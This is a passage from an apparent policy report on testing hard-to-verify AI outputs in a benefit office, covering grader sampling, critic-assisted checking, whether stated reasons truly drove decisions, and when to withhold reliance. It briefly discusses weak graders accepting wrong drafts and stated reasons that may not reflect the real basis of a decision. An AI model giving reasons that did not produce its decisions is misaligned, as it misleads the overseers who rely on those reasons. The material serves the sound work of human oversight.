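| The outcome is years away | Score the system's shorter forecasts as they resolve | Compare its probabilities for related events and dates | Accuracy drops sharply as forecasts get longer |
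| Checking one case is expensive | Have experts fully check a random sample | Use graders tested on that sample for the other cases | Experts find many errors in drafts that the graders passed |
| Nobody can observe the rejected option | Test predictions that follow from the stated reasons | Compare similar cases in which people chose differently | The predictions fail, or would have come true even if the reasons were false |
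| The checker knows less than the system | Test non-expert graders where experts know the answer | Add a critic whose objections the graders can check | Graders with help accept as many wrong drafts as graders without it |
| There is no agreed answer | Change one fact and check that the decision responds as the authority's rule requires | Check the factual claims separately | The decision changes with irrelevant facts |

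Many outputs face several obstacles at once. Advice to lower bus fares concerns both a distant future and a rejected alternative, so its evaluator would need the tests in both rows. Whichever rows apply, if the office plans to use the stated reasons to predict how the system will handle new cases, it should also test whether those reasons produced the decision.

### When to refuse reliance

Relying on a system means acting on its output without independently judging the case. The office should not rely on the system for any kind of case in which a pass does not noticeably raise the chance that the system is right. It also should not rely on the system where it has no comparable reference cases and a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse. For example, someone wrongly refused benefit may lose her home, so an office with no record of what happens to refused claimants has no basis for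 letting the system refuse claims unsupervised.

Where mistakes are easier to repair, the standard should be how accurately the office would decide cases without the system. If officials decide 70% of the reference cases correctly and the system decides 79%, rejecting it because it is not 95% accurate would leave more claimants with wrong decisions. The office has to test the officials on the same files, since their ordinary caseload may be easier or harder.

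Reliance is also unsafe when the person responsible doesn't understand what she is approving. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that AI-generated safety documents may look coherent even if no human understands the case they make. They propose that the decision-maker show she can explain the case, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it, and that she list what she does not understand and whether it matters. They devised such tests in trial scenarios but did not give them to anyone, so there is no evidence yet that passing leads to better decisions. Failing would still be informative, because if the head of the benefit office cannot name a result that would make her withdraw the system, she is not ready to approve it.

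Approval should lapse when the system, the graders or the claimants change substantially. After the mine accident, the reference cases from earlier years no longer represent the region's claims, so the office should send new claims to doctors until it has tested the system on injuries like the miners'. Until then, the office can have the system find documents, list the issues in a file and draft questions for the surgeon, as long as an official checks what the system finds and decides the appeal herself.
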